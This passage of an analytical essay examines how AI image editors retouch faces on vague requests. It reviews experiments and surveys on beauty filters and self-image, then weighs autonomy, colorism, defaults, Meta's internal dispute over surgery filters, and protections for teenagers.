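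For commercial editors, this explanation is an inference. Their developers have a motive to produce attractive faces, because voters on public leaderboards seem to favour them and a high ranking is good advertising. Their pictures also show signs of the same habits. Yang and colleagues report that the commercial models Nano Banana and Seedream 4.0 treated moles as defects and made skin look unnaturally glossy. But retouched training examples could produce those results without any reward model, and so could a system that rewrites "better" as "glowing skin" before the request reaches the editor.

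A resemblance between commercial and open editors also doesn't show that their developers trained them in the same way. *ScaleEdit-12M* lists several datasets that researchers made by collecting edits from GPT-4o and Nano Banana. An open editor trained on one of these datasets could have learned to smooth skin directly from a commercial editor's output.

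## What does seeing an improved version of oneself do to a person?

Suppose the editor sends the 52-year-old woman the younger version of her face, and she likes it. The picture could improve her opinion of herself, or it could leave her disappointed the next time she looks in the mirror. Experiments have found effects in both directions. Women felt worse about their faces after spending ten minutes editing a selfie, and adults who put a slimming filter on their own face felt worse than people who used a plain colour filter. But students in China felt better after seeing themselves through a popular beauty filter. Researchers measured each effect within minutes.

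Many people see improved versions of themselves. *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025) cites research by Rosalind Gill in which 90% of young women said they used filters to edit their photos before posting them.

### Why a better picture might hurt

Psychologists usually offer three explanations, which overlap.

According to self-discrepancy theory, which E. Tory Higgins proposed in 1987, people find it painful when who they think they are differs from who they would like to be. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a distinction from the same theory. Falling short of what you want for yourself tends to cause sadness, while falling short of what you think others expect tends to cause anxiety. If that is right, the edits made for "make me look better" and "make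 me look professional" could hurt in different ways, since a professional headshot shows how other people expect someone to look.

The second explanation is social comparison. People judge their looks by comparing themselves with others, and comparing themselves with someone better-looking usually makes them feel worse. In an edited selfie, they see a better-looking version of themselves. That comparison may be harder to dismiss than one with a film star, whose looks they can put down to different bone structure and a make-up artist.

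But such comparisons can also encourage people. *Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive* (Niu, 2021) distinguishes a contrast effect, in which the better face makes your own seem worse, from an assimilation effect, in which you see the better face as similar to your own and feel good about it. Assimilation should be more likely when the improvement seems attainable, so a picture of the woman after a good night's sleep should do her less harm than one of her at 35.

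The third explanation is self-objectification, the habit of looking at your own body as an observer would. Ozimek, Lainas and colleagues (2023), in *How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem*, argue that editing a photo encourages this. They add that someone who retouches a photo by hand decides what needs fixing, but a filter or AI system decides for her, and she may discover flaws she had never noticed. An instruction-guided editor could have this effect on the woman with the dim selfie, who might have had no opinion about her jaw until the editor narrowed it.

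Ozimek and colleagues surveyed 403 Instagram users. Those who edited their photos more tended to objectify themselves more and compare their looks with other people's more. Both habits were associated with feeling less attractive, which was associated with lower self-esteem. All three theories predict this pattern, but so does the simpler idea that people who feel unattractive edit their photos more. The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

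### Ten minutes with a selfie

Tiggemann, Anderberg and Brown (2020), in *Uploading your best self*, showed 130 women aged 18 to 30 Instagram pictures of either thin or average-sized women. Each participant then took a selfie on an iPad and had ten minutes to edit it. The researchers measured the women's mood and their dissatisfaction with their face and body at the start, after the Instagram pictures and after the editing.

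The pictures of thin women made participants feel worse but didn't lead them to edit their selfies more. After taking and editing the selfie, both groups were in a worse mood and less satisfied with their faces than before. Facial dissatisfaction rose most among the women who edited most heavily. Yet the women were "substantially happier" with the edited selfie than with the original, Marika Tiggemann told a Flinders University blog. Self-discrepancy theory predicts this combination of preferring the picture and liking one's own face less.

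However, the researchers randomly assigned only the Instagram pictures. All the women took and edited a selfie, so there was no comparison group that didn't edit. The drop in mood could have come from editing the selfie, taking it, or studying their own faces for ten minutes. Heavier editing might also be a sign of growing dissatisfaction rather than its cause.

An earlier experiment included the missing groups. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Posting selfies damages your self-image* (2018) describes how psychologists randomly assigned 110 female students to post an untouched selfie, a retouched selfie or no selfie. The women who posted selfies felt less confident and less attractive afterwards, even if they had been able to retouch them. Retouching therefore doesn't reliably protect people from feeling worse, and part of the harm that Tiggemann and colleagues observed probably came from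 the selfie rather than the editing.

### A slimming filter on one's own face

Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz tested whether seeing an improved picture of yourself is worse for you than seeing one of someone else. They recruited 187 American social media users aged 19 to 66 and randomly assigned each to one of three tasks. One group applied a face-slimming filter to their own image, a second watched a video of another person using it, and a third applied a neutral filter to their own image. The neutral filter only added a blue tint, according to PsyPost's *Social self-comparison*.

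People who used the slimming filter on themselves compared their real and filtered faces more, preferred the filtered one more and felt worse about themselves. They also expressed a stronger wish to lose weight and based more of their self-worth on their looks. Watching someone else use the filter had some of the same effects, but they were weaker. Reynolds also reports that anti-fat attitudes were 11% stronger among those who had used the filter.

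This is better evidence than the selfie study because participants were randomly assigned to see a slimmer version of themselves or not. The blue-tint group also looked at their own faces through the app, so looking at yourself can't alone explain the difference.

The claim that seeing your own filtered face is worse for you than seeing someone else's is less secure. According to a systematic review by Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026), *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, the first group answered questions about comparing themselves with their filtered image, while the second answered questions about comparing themselves with another person. A higher score on one set of questions therefore doesn't necessarily mean more comparison. The groups also ended up uneven, with 63, 79 and 45 people, after the researchers excluded some participants for using the wrong filter. If certain kinds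 of people were excluded more often, the groups may no longer have been equivalent, and Soman and colleagues found no check of this in the original paper.

The results also only partly support the theories. Comparing the real face with the filtered one helped explain the wish to lose weight and the self-objectification, but it did not explain changes in the gap between people's actual and desired bodies, which is central to self-discrepancy theory. A measure of what the researchers call body dysmorphic cognitions did explain those changes. It was based partly on how strongly people agreed that having their ideal looks would make them much happier, a belief that many people without any disorder share.

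### Students who felt better

In 2019 Amy Niu ran a study of 325 college-aged women in the United States and China. Some of them saw filtered pictures of themselves without being told the pictures had been altered. MIT Technology Review reports that the Chinese women felt better about themselves when they saw a filtered picture. The American women, 87% of whom were white, felt about the same either way.

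Niu's dissertation describes what appears to be the Chinese part of the study. She randomly assigned 150 first-year students, about 19 years old, to see themselves on an iPad through either the ordinary front camera or a beauty filter. The filter slimmed the face, enlarged the eyes, narrowed the nose and made the skin lighter and smoother. To disguise the purpose, she told the students they were evaluating a selfie app. They saw themselves briefly while checking the equipment and later had 15 seconds to judge the camera's resolution and colours.

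Afterwards, women in the filter group rated their own appearance more highly (β = 0.17, p = 0.021) and were in a better mood (β = 0.21, p = 0.009) than women in the other group. With two groups of equal size, doubling β gives the approximate difference between them in standard deviations. The filter therefore raised women's satisfaction with their looks by about a third of a standard deviation, which would put the average woman in the filter group above roughly 63% of the other group. The effect is modest, but noticeable given how briefly the women looked at the screen.

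When Niu asked, 93% of the women in the filter group said the camera was in beauty mode, so they weren't simply fooled. Those who noticed more enhancement felt better than those who noticed less. Niu had expected the reverse, because a filtered face that seemed only slightly enhanced would seem more attainable. The result counts against the idea that an improved picture helps only when the improvement seems small enough to be real.

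Niu's third measure was implicit self-esteem, which a computer tests by timing how quickly someone pairs words like "me" with pleasant or unpleasant words. It fell in both groups and, in one analysis, fell further in the filter group. That could be an early sign of harm that the women weren't aware of. But, as Niu acknowledges, the filter group started with higher implicit self-esteem, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second test whatever happens in between.

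The benefit may have appeared because the plain camera lowered the students' self-esteem, not because the filter raised it. Selfie apps in China typically apply a beauty filter by default, so many of these students may have been unused to seeing themselves without one. Zhang, Hao and Li (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror, Am I Beautiful?*, interviewed 45 Chinese filter users and found that some retouched their pictures only moderately while others avoided their unedited images altogether. Niu's students may have had similar habits. A third group that saw no picture of themselves would have settled which explanation is right.

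The difference between the Chinese and American results is also hard to interpret. Niu attributes it to cultural differences in beauty standards and in how susceptible people are to filters, but it could also depend on the filter she used. She chose the dissertation's filter because five students from the same Chinese university liked it best, and a filter chosen that way might flatter white Americans less.

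### Why the results differ

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments that found harm and those that found benefit also had people do different things. Tiggemann and colleagues had women search their own faces for things to fix, while Niu's participants saw a finished result without doing any editing.

Someone who types "make me look better" is more like Niu's students, since the editor does the searching for her. But unlike them, she also has the original photo, and comparing it with the result shows her exactly which features the editor changed to improve her looks. A reasonable guess is that the effect falls somewhere between the two, but this still needs to be tested.

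Results may also depend on how people feel about their looks beforehand. Soman and colleagues describe experiments by Ana Javornik and others (2021) in which people saw themselves in a digital mirror that added make-up. In the first, people who already thought well of their looks perceived a larger gap between their actual and ideal attractiveness, mainly because they now rated their real faces lower. In the second, people with lower self-esteem perceived a smaller gap because their ideal became less demanding. These findings don't fit the common assumption that an improved picture harms insecure people most.

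### Does the anxiety come first?

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show what months of filter use do to someone. Ma and colleagues surveyed 339 Chinese women aged 18 to 35 twice, six months apart, about their appearance anxiety and use of beauty filters. They wanted to know whether filters make women anxious and whether anxious women turn to filters.

They found evidence for both. Women who were more anxious in the first survey used filters more in the second (β = 0.28), and women who used filters more in the first survey were more anxious in the second (β = 0.45). Both figures account for where each woman started. The second means that if two women were equally anxious at first, the one who scored a standard deviation higher on filter use would on average be 0.45 standard deviations more anxious six months later.

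This is a large association, and there are reasons to be careful with it.

- It compares different women with each other. Ma and colleagues say plainly that it doesn't show that an individual became more anxious after she started using filters more. Average anxiety actually fell slightly over the six months.
- The researchers didn't measure general tendencies to worry. A woman who worries about everything might use filters more and also become more anxious about her looks.
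- Filters were not special. Looking for likes and comments on one's appearance predicted later anxiety even more strongly (β = 0.50), and looking up beauty advice did so almost as strongly (β = 0.38). Ma and colleagues analysed the three habits separately, although women with one tended to have the others.
- Filter use in the first survey correlated more strongly with anxiety in the second (0.57) than with anxiety at the time (0.46). It even predicted later anxiety better than earlier anxiety did (0.47). Associations usually weaken with time, so another study should repeat this before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

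If anxious women turn to filters, a survey will find more anxiety among filter users even if filters are harmless. This reverse path probably explains some of the association in surveys like the one by Ozimek and colleagues.

Ma and colleagues also asked how well women understood that appearance pictures on social media are mostly edited. They found no reliable sign that knowing this made anxiety less likely to lead, through fear of other people's judgement, to using filters.

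### Eight studies

Soman and colleagues searched two databases for research published between January 2021 and May 2026 on AI-enhanced versions of the self, and kept eight studies from 624 records. Four of the eight used cross-sectional surveys, which question people once, and two of those used no other method. Three of the surveys together covered 1,656 people. The only study that the review classes purely as a randomised experiment, by Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz, had 187 participants.

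The strongest associations in the review come from surveys. One Indian study found that people who used AI beauty filters more had a markedly worse body image (β = 0.65). All the participants already used such filters, so the study couldn't compare them with people who don't. The reverse path that Ma and colleagues found could also explain part of the result.

The review's main conclusion is that harm comes mostly from pictures that idealise a person, and that other altered pictures are neutral or even helpful. The best evidence for this is a survey of 536 British users of Instagram filters. Those who used filters to present an ideal self accepted themselves less (β = −0.27), while those who wanted to show their true self, or to try out a different one, accepted themselves slightly more (β = 0.15 for each). This suggests that the effect of an edit depends on its purpose as well as its size.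 But the finding is about people's motives for using filters, and people who accept themselves may be less interested in an ideal version.

The review also cites an experiment with cartoon avatars as evidence that a changed self-image can help. Thirty-two people did group tasks over video, sometimes with their real faces and sometimes as avatars, and their self-esteem was about one standard deviation higher with the avatars (d = 1.05). Only eight said their avatar showed an ideal self. The avatars may have helped because people no longer had to look at their own faces during the call, not because they saw improved versions of themselves.

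The experiments in the review tested live filters, virtual make-up and avatars, not instruction-guided editors. None of the eight studies measured whether people appreciated their bodies, as opposed to disliking them. A later experiment by Dietel and Vocks (2026), on filtered pictures of people's own and others' faces, did measure appreciation, but it didn't test whether seeing the filter changed it.

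### Body dysmorphic disorder and cosmetic surgery

Body dysmorphic disorder is a psychiatric condition in which someone is preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that other people can barely see. It causes serious distress, well beyond that of disliking your nose in photos.

Concern about filters and this disorder began in clinics. Allure Philippines' *Face Value* credits the British cosmetic doctor Tijion Esho with coining "Snapchat dysmorphia" in 2018 to describe the growing number of patients who asked for procedures to make them look more like their filtered selfies. A 2022 article in a dermatology journal used the broader term "filter dysmorphia".

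Esho described a kind of request, although both terms sound like diagnoses. A patient who brings a filtered selfie may have body dysmorphic disorder, or she may have found that a picture is the easiest way to explain what she wants. Doctors' accounts are good evidence that such patients exist, but not of how common they are among people who use filters, because doctors don't see the people who are content with their filtered selfies or have forgotten about them.

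Some young people say that editing photos of themselves led directly to cosmetic treatment. In an interview reported in the University of Newcastle's *Perfect bodies and perfect lives*, 20-year-old Freya said that once she started editing her body in photos, she wanted to change it in real life, and that this was why she began getting lip and cheek filler. Her account is better evidence of motive than a doctor's impression, but it is still one person's explanation of her own decision.

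Soman and colleagues surveyed 340 students at San Diego State University, all recent TikTok users, and report that 18% scored above the cutoff for probable body dysmorphic disorder or an eating disorder. This figure is easy to misuse because it combines two kinds of disorder, comes from a questionnaire rather than a clinician's diagnosis, and describes students at a single university, 83% of whom were women. It also doesn't measure the effect of filters, because the survey had no comparison group of students who had never used them.

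The same survey did find that students who used appearance-improving filters more often were more worried about their looks. Students who used "goofy" filters more often were also more worried, but that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the use of appearance-improving filters. This is some evidence that the worry is related to looking better rather than to filters in general, although worry may also affect which filters students choose.

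An instruction-guided editor could make it easier for a patient to bring a picture to a surgeon. She can ask for a narrower nose and get a realistic photo of herself with it, rather than having to find a filter that makes that change. The clinical reports here are all about filters, so they don't show whether these editors will lead more people to want surgery.

### What other people see

An improved picture also changes how others treat the person in it, mostly in her favour. People tend to assume that attractive strangers have other good qualities, a bias known as the halo effect. Gulati and colleagues used their 462 filtered faces to measure it. They asked 2,748 people to rate ten pictures each, on seven-point scales, for attractiveness and traits such as intelligence and trustworthiness. Nobody saw the same person both with and without the filter. Nobody knew that half the pictures were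 filtered either, so the results might have been different if the filtered pictures had been labelled.

The raters found 96% of the people more attractive with the filter and nobody less attractive. The average rating rose from 3.57 to 5.01. The raters also thought the filtered people were more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy.

To see how strongly attractiveness influenced each trait, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings:

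trait = β₀ + β₁ × attractiveness

β₁ shows how much higher a face scores on the trait for each extra point of attractiveness. Since a line fitted in this way passes through the averages, it also gives the approximate average score for each trait:

| Trait | β₁ before | β₁ after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
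| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.38 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

Strangers rate a person as about half a point more intelligent in a photo with a filter that takes a second to apply. That is a real advantage on a job site or a dating app, so people's wish for a better picture is not mere vanity.

β₁ for intelligence fell by more than half. Among filtered faces, being more attractive than the others made much less difference to how intelligent someone seemed. Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters could therefore reduce the bias. That would work only if nearly everyone used them. If half the applicants for a job filtered their photos, the other half would be at a disadvantage that they didn't have before.

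Men and women did not benefit equally. Raters of both sexes found the women more attractive than the men but less intelligent, and the difference in intelligence ratings grew after filtering, especially among male raters. Gulati and colleagues also write that men rated women as less intelligent after beautification than before. This is the study's best-known result, but it comes from an analysis that rescaled the filtered and unfiltered ratings separately, and the researchers warn against comparing the two sets directly. It is safer to conclude that the filter left women further behind men in perceived intelligence. A woman who asks for a better picture for her job applications might want to know that.

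Male raters' judgments of trustworthiness also shifted. Without the filter, they considered the women more trustworthy than the men, but with it they saw no difference.

### Recognising a slightly better face

People may not notice a small improvement to their own face. Niu describes two experiments by Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch (2008), who used software to make more and less attractive versions of participants' portraits. In one, participants had to pick the original from the set, and on average they were more likely to choose an improved version. In the other, they had to find their own face among strangers' faces as quickly as possible. They were fastest with an improved picture, slower with the original and slowest with a less attractive version.

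People with higher implicit self-esteem were more likely to choose an improved version of themselves, but self-reported self-esteem made no difference. Epley and Whitchurch concluded that the bias is largely automatic. If so, asking users to look carefully may not remove it.

This makes a user's approval weak evidence that an editor left her face alone. She could sincerely say "that's me" about a picture in which her nose is a little narrower, even if her sister notices the difference at once. It also suggests that small edits may be less harmful than large ones, because she won't see a gap between her face and a picture she accepts as accurate. But her real face may then disappoint her in the next unedited photo. The experiments measured recognition, not how people felt afterwards, so they don't directly support either prediction.

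### Who the evidence covers

The causal evidence covers only short-term changes in how people feel about themselves, mostly among young women. A slimming filter on one's own face can make adults feel worse than a neutral filter does, and a beauty filter can make Chinese students feel better than an ordinary camera does. Filter use could plausibly cause lasting anxiety, but the evidence for that is correlational.

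Few participants in this research were men. The selfie experiments, Niu's studies and the survey by Ma and colleagues included only women, as were 156 of Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's 187 participants. Ozimek and colleagues surveyed 85 men. They also cite earlier research in which photo editing was associated with body dissatisfaction in both sexes, but this again doesn't show that one causes the other.

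The gap is more serious for people with darker skin, since the audits found that they are more likely to get lighter skin without asking for it. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's participants included 153 white people. Niu's students felt better with a filter that lightened skin, but it also changed many other features. Her result also may not hold for someone who has been bullied for having dark skin.

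Amira Adawe, who runs a Minnesota organisation that campaigns against skin lightening, told MIT Technology Review that she often has to point out to girls in her workshops that their filters are lightening their skin. They answer that it is just a filter, and many of them think they look beautiful with it. Lise, a Haitian American woman whose classmates had bullied her for her dark skin, once spent $600 on a camera that she hoped would make her look less dark. Adawe worries that the girls in her workshops come to see their own colour as the thing that needs correcting. A questionnaire given right after they used a filter would miss this, and might well record an improvement in mood.

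Older people are also scarce in these studies. Tiggemann and colleagues included no one over 30, Ma and colleagues no one over 35, and Niu's students were about 19. A woman of 52 who sees herself without wrinkles may remember having that face, which could make the picture either more comforting or more painful to her than a slimmer face is to a student. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz included people her age, but their filter slimmed the face rather than making it look younger.

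## Who should decide what counts as better?

Better psychological research would not fully answer this question. Even if studies showed that the average user feels happier after seeing a lighter, smoother version of herself, it wouldn't follow that an editor should lighten the 52-year-old woman's skin when she typed only "make me look better". She may not be average, and she could reasonably object to the change even if it cheered her up.

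Much depends on whether the user asked for the specific change. "Lighten my skin" and "remove my scar" are explicit requests because they name the edit. A request is inferred when the editor has to work out the edit from something vaguer. Arguments about beauty filters tend to blur the two because choosing a filter falls between them. The user picks the filter, but she can't tell from a label like "Cute baby face" how it will change her jaw.

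### The user's own picture

An adult may dye her hair, wear makeup or pay a surgeon to reshape her nose. Editing a photo is milder than any of these, and she can undo it. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's choices to prevent harm to other people, but not merely for her own good. On that view, she should be free to use a slimming filter even if it might make her feel worse. An image model that responds to "lighten my skin" with a lecture on colorism treats her as if she has never thought about her own skin.

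The usual objection to lightening a woman's skin at her request is that the wish isn't really her own. Lise, whose classmates bullied her for her dark skin, told MIT Technology Review that she used to go home and scrub herself with her mother's bleach cream, and it is hard to call a preference that began that way free. But people also pick up the wish for a tan or whiter teeth from others. An editor that overrode only the wishes it classed as unhealthy could refuse to change a Black woman's skin colour while giving a white woman her tan. Lise eventually stopped editing her skin colour after therapy and several years, and a refusal from an app would probably not have made her stop sooner.

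Autonomy is a strong argument for carrying out explicit requests but a poor one for carrying out inferred requests, although companies sometimes use it for both. If a woman types "make me look better" and the editor lightens her skin, her autonomy doesn't justify the change, because she didn't choose lighter skin.

Even if most people who type those words want retouching, as a defender could argue, retouching by default applies someone else's preference to the faces of those who don't. Unwanted retouching is also harder for users to catch than missing retouching. A user who wanted smoother skin and didn't get it will notice and can ask again, but one whose skin became slightly lighter may never notice, since people often accept a slightly improved picture as their real face.

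### What many small edits add up to

In *Perfect Me* (2018), the philosopher Heather Widdows argues that beauty has become an ethical ideal, meaning that people judge themselves and others as better or worse for how hard they try to be thin, firm, smooth and young. As more people work towards this ideal, the minimum standard rises. Removing body hair, for instance, was once optional, but many women now feel they can't skip it without seeming to neglect themselves. Widdows doesn't blame individuals, but she thinks "it was her choice" is an inadequate defence of a practice when each person who joins in makes it harder for everyone else to stay out.

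Some arithmetic shows how harmless edits could have this effect. The filter that Gulati and colleagues tested raised the average attractiveness rating by 1.44 points on a seven-point scale. Imagine ten job applicants and an employer who is swayed only by how each compares with the group:

standing = own rating − average rating of all ten

If one of ten applicants filters her photo, her rating rises by 1.44 points and the average by 0.144. Her standing relative to the average improves by about 1.3 points, and the other nine each lose about 0.14. If all ten use the filter, each with a sensible reason, nobody's standing changes, but the employer receives ten photos that look less like the applicants.

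This is the bleakest version of the argument because it assumes that looks matter only by comparison. That is roughly true when applicants compete for one job, but much less true of a family album, where a woman can enjoy a good picture of herself without looking better than her cousins.

Colorism makes the problem worse because the standard disadvantages some people before anyone edits a photo. Halle, a biracial woman with fairly light skin, told MIT Technology Review that she and her friends compared their matches on dating apps, and those who identify as Black or Afro-Latina got fewer. One group of friends is weak evidence of a general pattern. But if the pattern holds, a dark-skinned woman has a practical reason to lighten her profile picture. Doing so makes the next dark-skinned woman look a little darker by comparison.

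Amira Adawe, the Minnesota campaigner against skin lightening, therefore wants a complete ban on filters that lighten faces, and has emailed Snapchat to ask for one. Snapchat's parent company, Snap, told the magazine that its rules prohibit discrimination and stereotypes and that it tests its filters on a wide range of skin tones. Such testing can show whether a filter works on dark skin, but Adawe objects to lightening filters even when they work as intended.

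This is probably not enough to justify refusing "lighten my skin". One edited portrait contributes almost nothing to the norm, while the refusal falls entirely on one person, who is likely to be someone the norm already disadvantages. The argument is much stronger against inferred edits. If a provider lets its editor lighten skin on a vague request, that decision changes a very large number of faces in the same direction, and the provider can stop it without refusing anyone anything.

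The evidence that edited photos make tastes more uniform is weak. Meitu's chief executive accepted some of the blame for uniform tastes in China, but films, advertising and cosmetics had a similar influence, and their effects are difficult to separate from those of edited photos.

### A default is already a decision

A provider that releases whatever its model produces is still choosing what counts as better. An editor asked to "make me look better" has to return something, and even returning the photo untouched is a choice. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made a similar point about cafeterias in 2003. Some dish has to come first on the counter, and its position will affect what people eat, so the manager influences them whether or not she wants to. Likewise, a company whose staff have never discussed skin colour still ships a default, which comes from its retouchers, its raters and whichever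 older model it built on.

People also tend to keep default settings. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*, reports testimony by George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Meta, about a prompt that tells teenagers to take a break from scrolling. Very few teenagers used it when Instagram introduced it. Volichenko's team wanted to turn it on automatically for younger teens, because people are far more likely to use a feature that is already on. He testified that the team didn't get approval because of the effect on the company's core metrics. Meta later turned the prompt on by default when it launched separate accounts for teenagers in 2024.

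Changing someone's nose is very different from showing a prompt about scrolling, but a default is, if anything, harder to escape in a portrait. A teenager can find the prompt in a settings menu, but a woman who doesn't know that the editor lightened her skin has no reason to look for a way to turn that off.

The cafeteria argument makes the provider responsible for the default but doesn't establish which default to choose, so it doesn't justify a company applying its own idea of a pretty face. It applies less to explicit requests, though even these leave some of the result to the provider's training. "Lighten my skin" doesn't specify how much, and a model that has learned to associate pale skin with narrow noses might narrow the user's nose as well.

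All three arguments count against changing lasting features on a guess. They conflict when someone explicitly asks for such a change, because autonomy supports making the edit, while the shared standard is a reason to regret it.

### Cultures, scars and gender

An image editor could improve its guess about what a user means by "better" by offering each user the local standard. Amy Niu told MIT Technology Review that technology companies are already tailoring filters to the needs of different groups, and Douyin's stronger lightening is consistent with that.

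A model that tried to follow a user's own cultural standard of beauty would first have to work out which standard that is. Rona Wang, an Asian American student in Massachusetts, asked for a professional headshot and got back one in which she looked white. Her location would have suggested one standard and her face another, and neither would have shown that she wanted only a professional photo. People within one country also disagree. India has long had a large market for skin-lightening cream, and it also has vocal campaigns against it. In 2020, after years of criticism, Unilever renamed its best-known brand there from Fair & Lovely to Glow & Lovely. An editor that lightened Indian users' skin out of respect for Indian culture would be taking a side in that dispute.

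Visible differences such as scars, birthmarks and facial paralysis show most clearly why a model should treat explicit and inferred requests differently. *ScaleEdit-12M* uses a model judge that counts improved symmetry as beautification. By that standard, an image editor would score well for straightening the smile of a man with paralysis on one side of his face. If he had asked only to look better, the edit would imply that his face was the problem, and it could leave his family with a picture that doesn't look like him.

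Yet if he asks for a symmetrical smile, he should get one. He may be tired of strangers' questions, or he may want to see how he looked before a stroke. Some campaigners worry that erasing visible differences from pictures makes them seem stranger in person, which is the shared-standard argument again. But it would be odd to refuse him for that reason while the same editor smooths everybody else's wrinkles on request.

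Gender raises a similar difficulty. TikTok's Bold Glamour seems to sort people by gender, and it gave some Black women the men's version. An editor that guesses the same way could put lipstick on a man with long hair. If it edited a transgender woman as a man, the result could be worse for her than no edit. But if she asks for a softer jaw, the edit may make the picture look more like the person she knows herself to be. A provider that blocked all jaw changes in response to complaints about facial slimming would block hers too.

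### Meta and the surgery filters

Executives at Meta argued over most of these points in 2019 and 2020, and juries saw their emails in 2026. The evidence is partial, because lawyers suing the company selected the emails and the witnesses were defending six-year-old decisions. But the emails show the reasons people gave each other at the time.

Instagram had temporarily banned filters that imitated cosmetic surgery, and Meta was deciding whether to lift the ban. According to The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026), the policy, communications and well-being teams preferred to keep it while they gathered more data on possible harm to teenage girls. Nick Clegg, who then ran global affairs, warned that if Meta lifted the ban it would "rightly" be accused of "putting growth over responsibility". Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president of product design,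 wanted to make the ban permanent.

Rolling Stone India's *Instagram Head Adam Mosseri Testifies, Says ‘Problematic Use’ Is Not ‘Clinical Addiction’* (2026) reports executives' objections to a ban. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, found the research "compelling" but feared that a strict ban would only push users to apps with fewer restrictions. John Hegeman, another senior executive, asked whether the policy was too focused on the United States and warned that it could make Meta less competitive in India and other Asian markets. In March 2020 Mosseri supported an option that would restore all the filters but keep the most extreme ones out of Instagram's recommendations. He testified that he may have misread the email outlining the options.

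Meta eventually restored most of the filters but still banned those it judged to promote plastic surgery. According to Fortune (2026), Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles that Meta would neither make beauty filters itself nor recommend them to users. He considered a complete ban "paternalistic".

In April 2020, Gould Stewart wrote to Zuckerberg, "I don't think it's the right call given the risks", and mentioned the pressure on her two teenage daughters. *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears* (Hughes, 2026) reports on emails in which several executives opposed the filters and planned to confront Zuckerberg. Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears* reports that a former executive responsible for ethical innovation testified at the same trial that Zuckerberg had shut out her concerns about teenagers. She also described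 Meta's employees as generally well intentioned about safety.

Zuckerberg's charge of paternalism is reasonable when applied to adults. But the internal dispute was largely about teenage girls, and most people accept some paternalism towards them.

The disagreement over evidence was about who had to prove what. Zuckerberg wanted proof of harm before restricting the filters, while the well-being team wanted more data before releasing them. Meta consulted 18 outside experts, and the plaintiff's lawyer said that all of them raised concerns, according to Education Week (2026). Zuckerberg replied that he has a "high bar" for limiting what people can express. In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, reported by Fortune (2026), he said the anecdotal examples had not convinced him that harm was clear. He was right that there was little causal evidence in 2020, and it is still limited to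 short-term effects. But there was also little evidence that the filters were safe.

Bosworth's argument about other apps is plausible, though the published emails include no figures for how many users would have left. The same argument would excuse almost any product with a less scrupulous competitor. It also applies only when an app refuses a request. A user who types "make me look better" and gets a photo with better lighting and her nose unchanged has no reason to switch apps, because she can still ask for a narrower nose.

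Mosseri testified that Meta tried "only allowing effects you could recreate with makeup" but had trouble defining the line. Foundation can lighten skin, and shading can make a nose look narrower from the front, so this rule would permit some of the most disputed effects. By 2023 Meta was describing its rule differently, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that it banned filters that "directly promote" cosmetic surgery, changes in skin colour or extreme weight loss. Under that wording, whether a filter is banned seems to depend on its message as much as its effect. A filter that draws a surgeon's pen marks on a face plainly promotes surgery, but one that shrinks the nose may not, and nose-shrinking filters were common on Instagram.

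Neither rule is easy to apply to an instruction-guided editor, which has no catalogue of filters for a moderator to inspect. Meta's compromise is easier to apply. It allowed other people to create beauty filters and users to look for them, but the company itself would not make or recommend any. When an editor narrows a nose in response to "make me look better", the provider's own model makes the effect, and the provider in practice recommends it by presenting it as the answer to the request. So even the permissive side of Meta's dispute offers little support for making such changes by default.

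The courts have not settled whether the filters were harmful. In the Los Angeles case, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, but the verdict concerned the design of the apps as a whole, including the filters. ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026) reports that both companies planned to appeal.

### Children and teenagers

Mill said that his principle did not apply to children, and the big platforms now make the same exception for appearance effects. In November 2024 TikTok announced that it would restrict under-18s' use of effects that change their looks, for instance by enlarging the eyes, plumping the lips or smoothing the skin. Obvious joke effects, such as animal ears, stayed available.

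Meta agreed to go further in an August 2026 settlement with a large group of US states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced the deal, and PPC Land (2026) reports that a federal judge signed it the same day, giving Meta six months to change its products. Meta (2026) says it already blocked teenagers from cosmetic surgery filters and will now block "extreme makeup" filters too. In 2020 the company had treated makeup as acceptable. Parents can lift the new two-hour daily limit on the apps, but Meta lists no such exception for the filters.

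An instruction-guided editor may have two clues to a user's age, the birthday on the account and the face in the photo. Teenagers can lie about their birthday, and even good age estimators are off by two or three years on average, so they can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. The account and the face may also belong to different people, as when a mother uploads a picture of her 14-year-old.

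The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, welcomed the removal of surgery filters but argued that a child's protection shouldn't depend on how much a company says it knows about that child. When a request is vague, a provider can follow that advice completely by not letting its editor change anyone's bone structure or skin colour. A teenager who has lied about her age then gets the same protection as one who hasn't.

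Explicit requests do require the model to guess the person's age. Removing a spot from a school photo is fine at any age. If the request is to slim a face that looks about 15, the model should refuse without proof of age, even though asking for it will sometimes annoy a young-looking adult.

### Somebody else's face

The argument from autonomy applies to a person's own picture, and it is often unclear whose picture the model is editing. "Make me look better" suggests that the user is the person in the photo, though someone else could have typed it. "Make her look better" shows that the user is someone else, but not whether the woman in the photo agreed.

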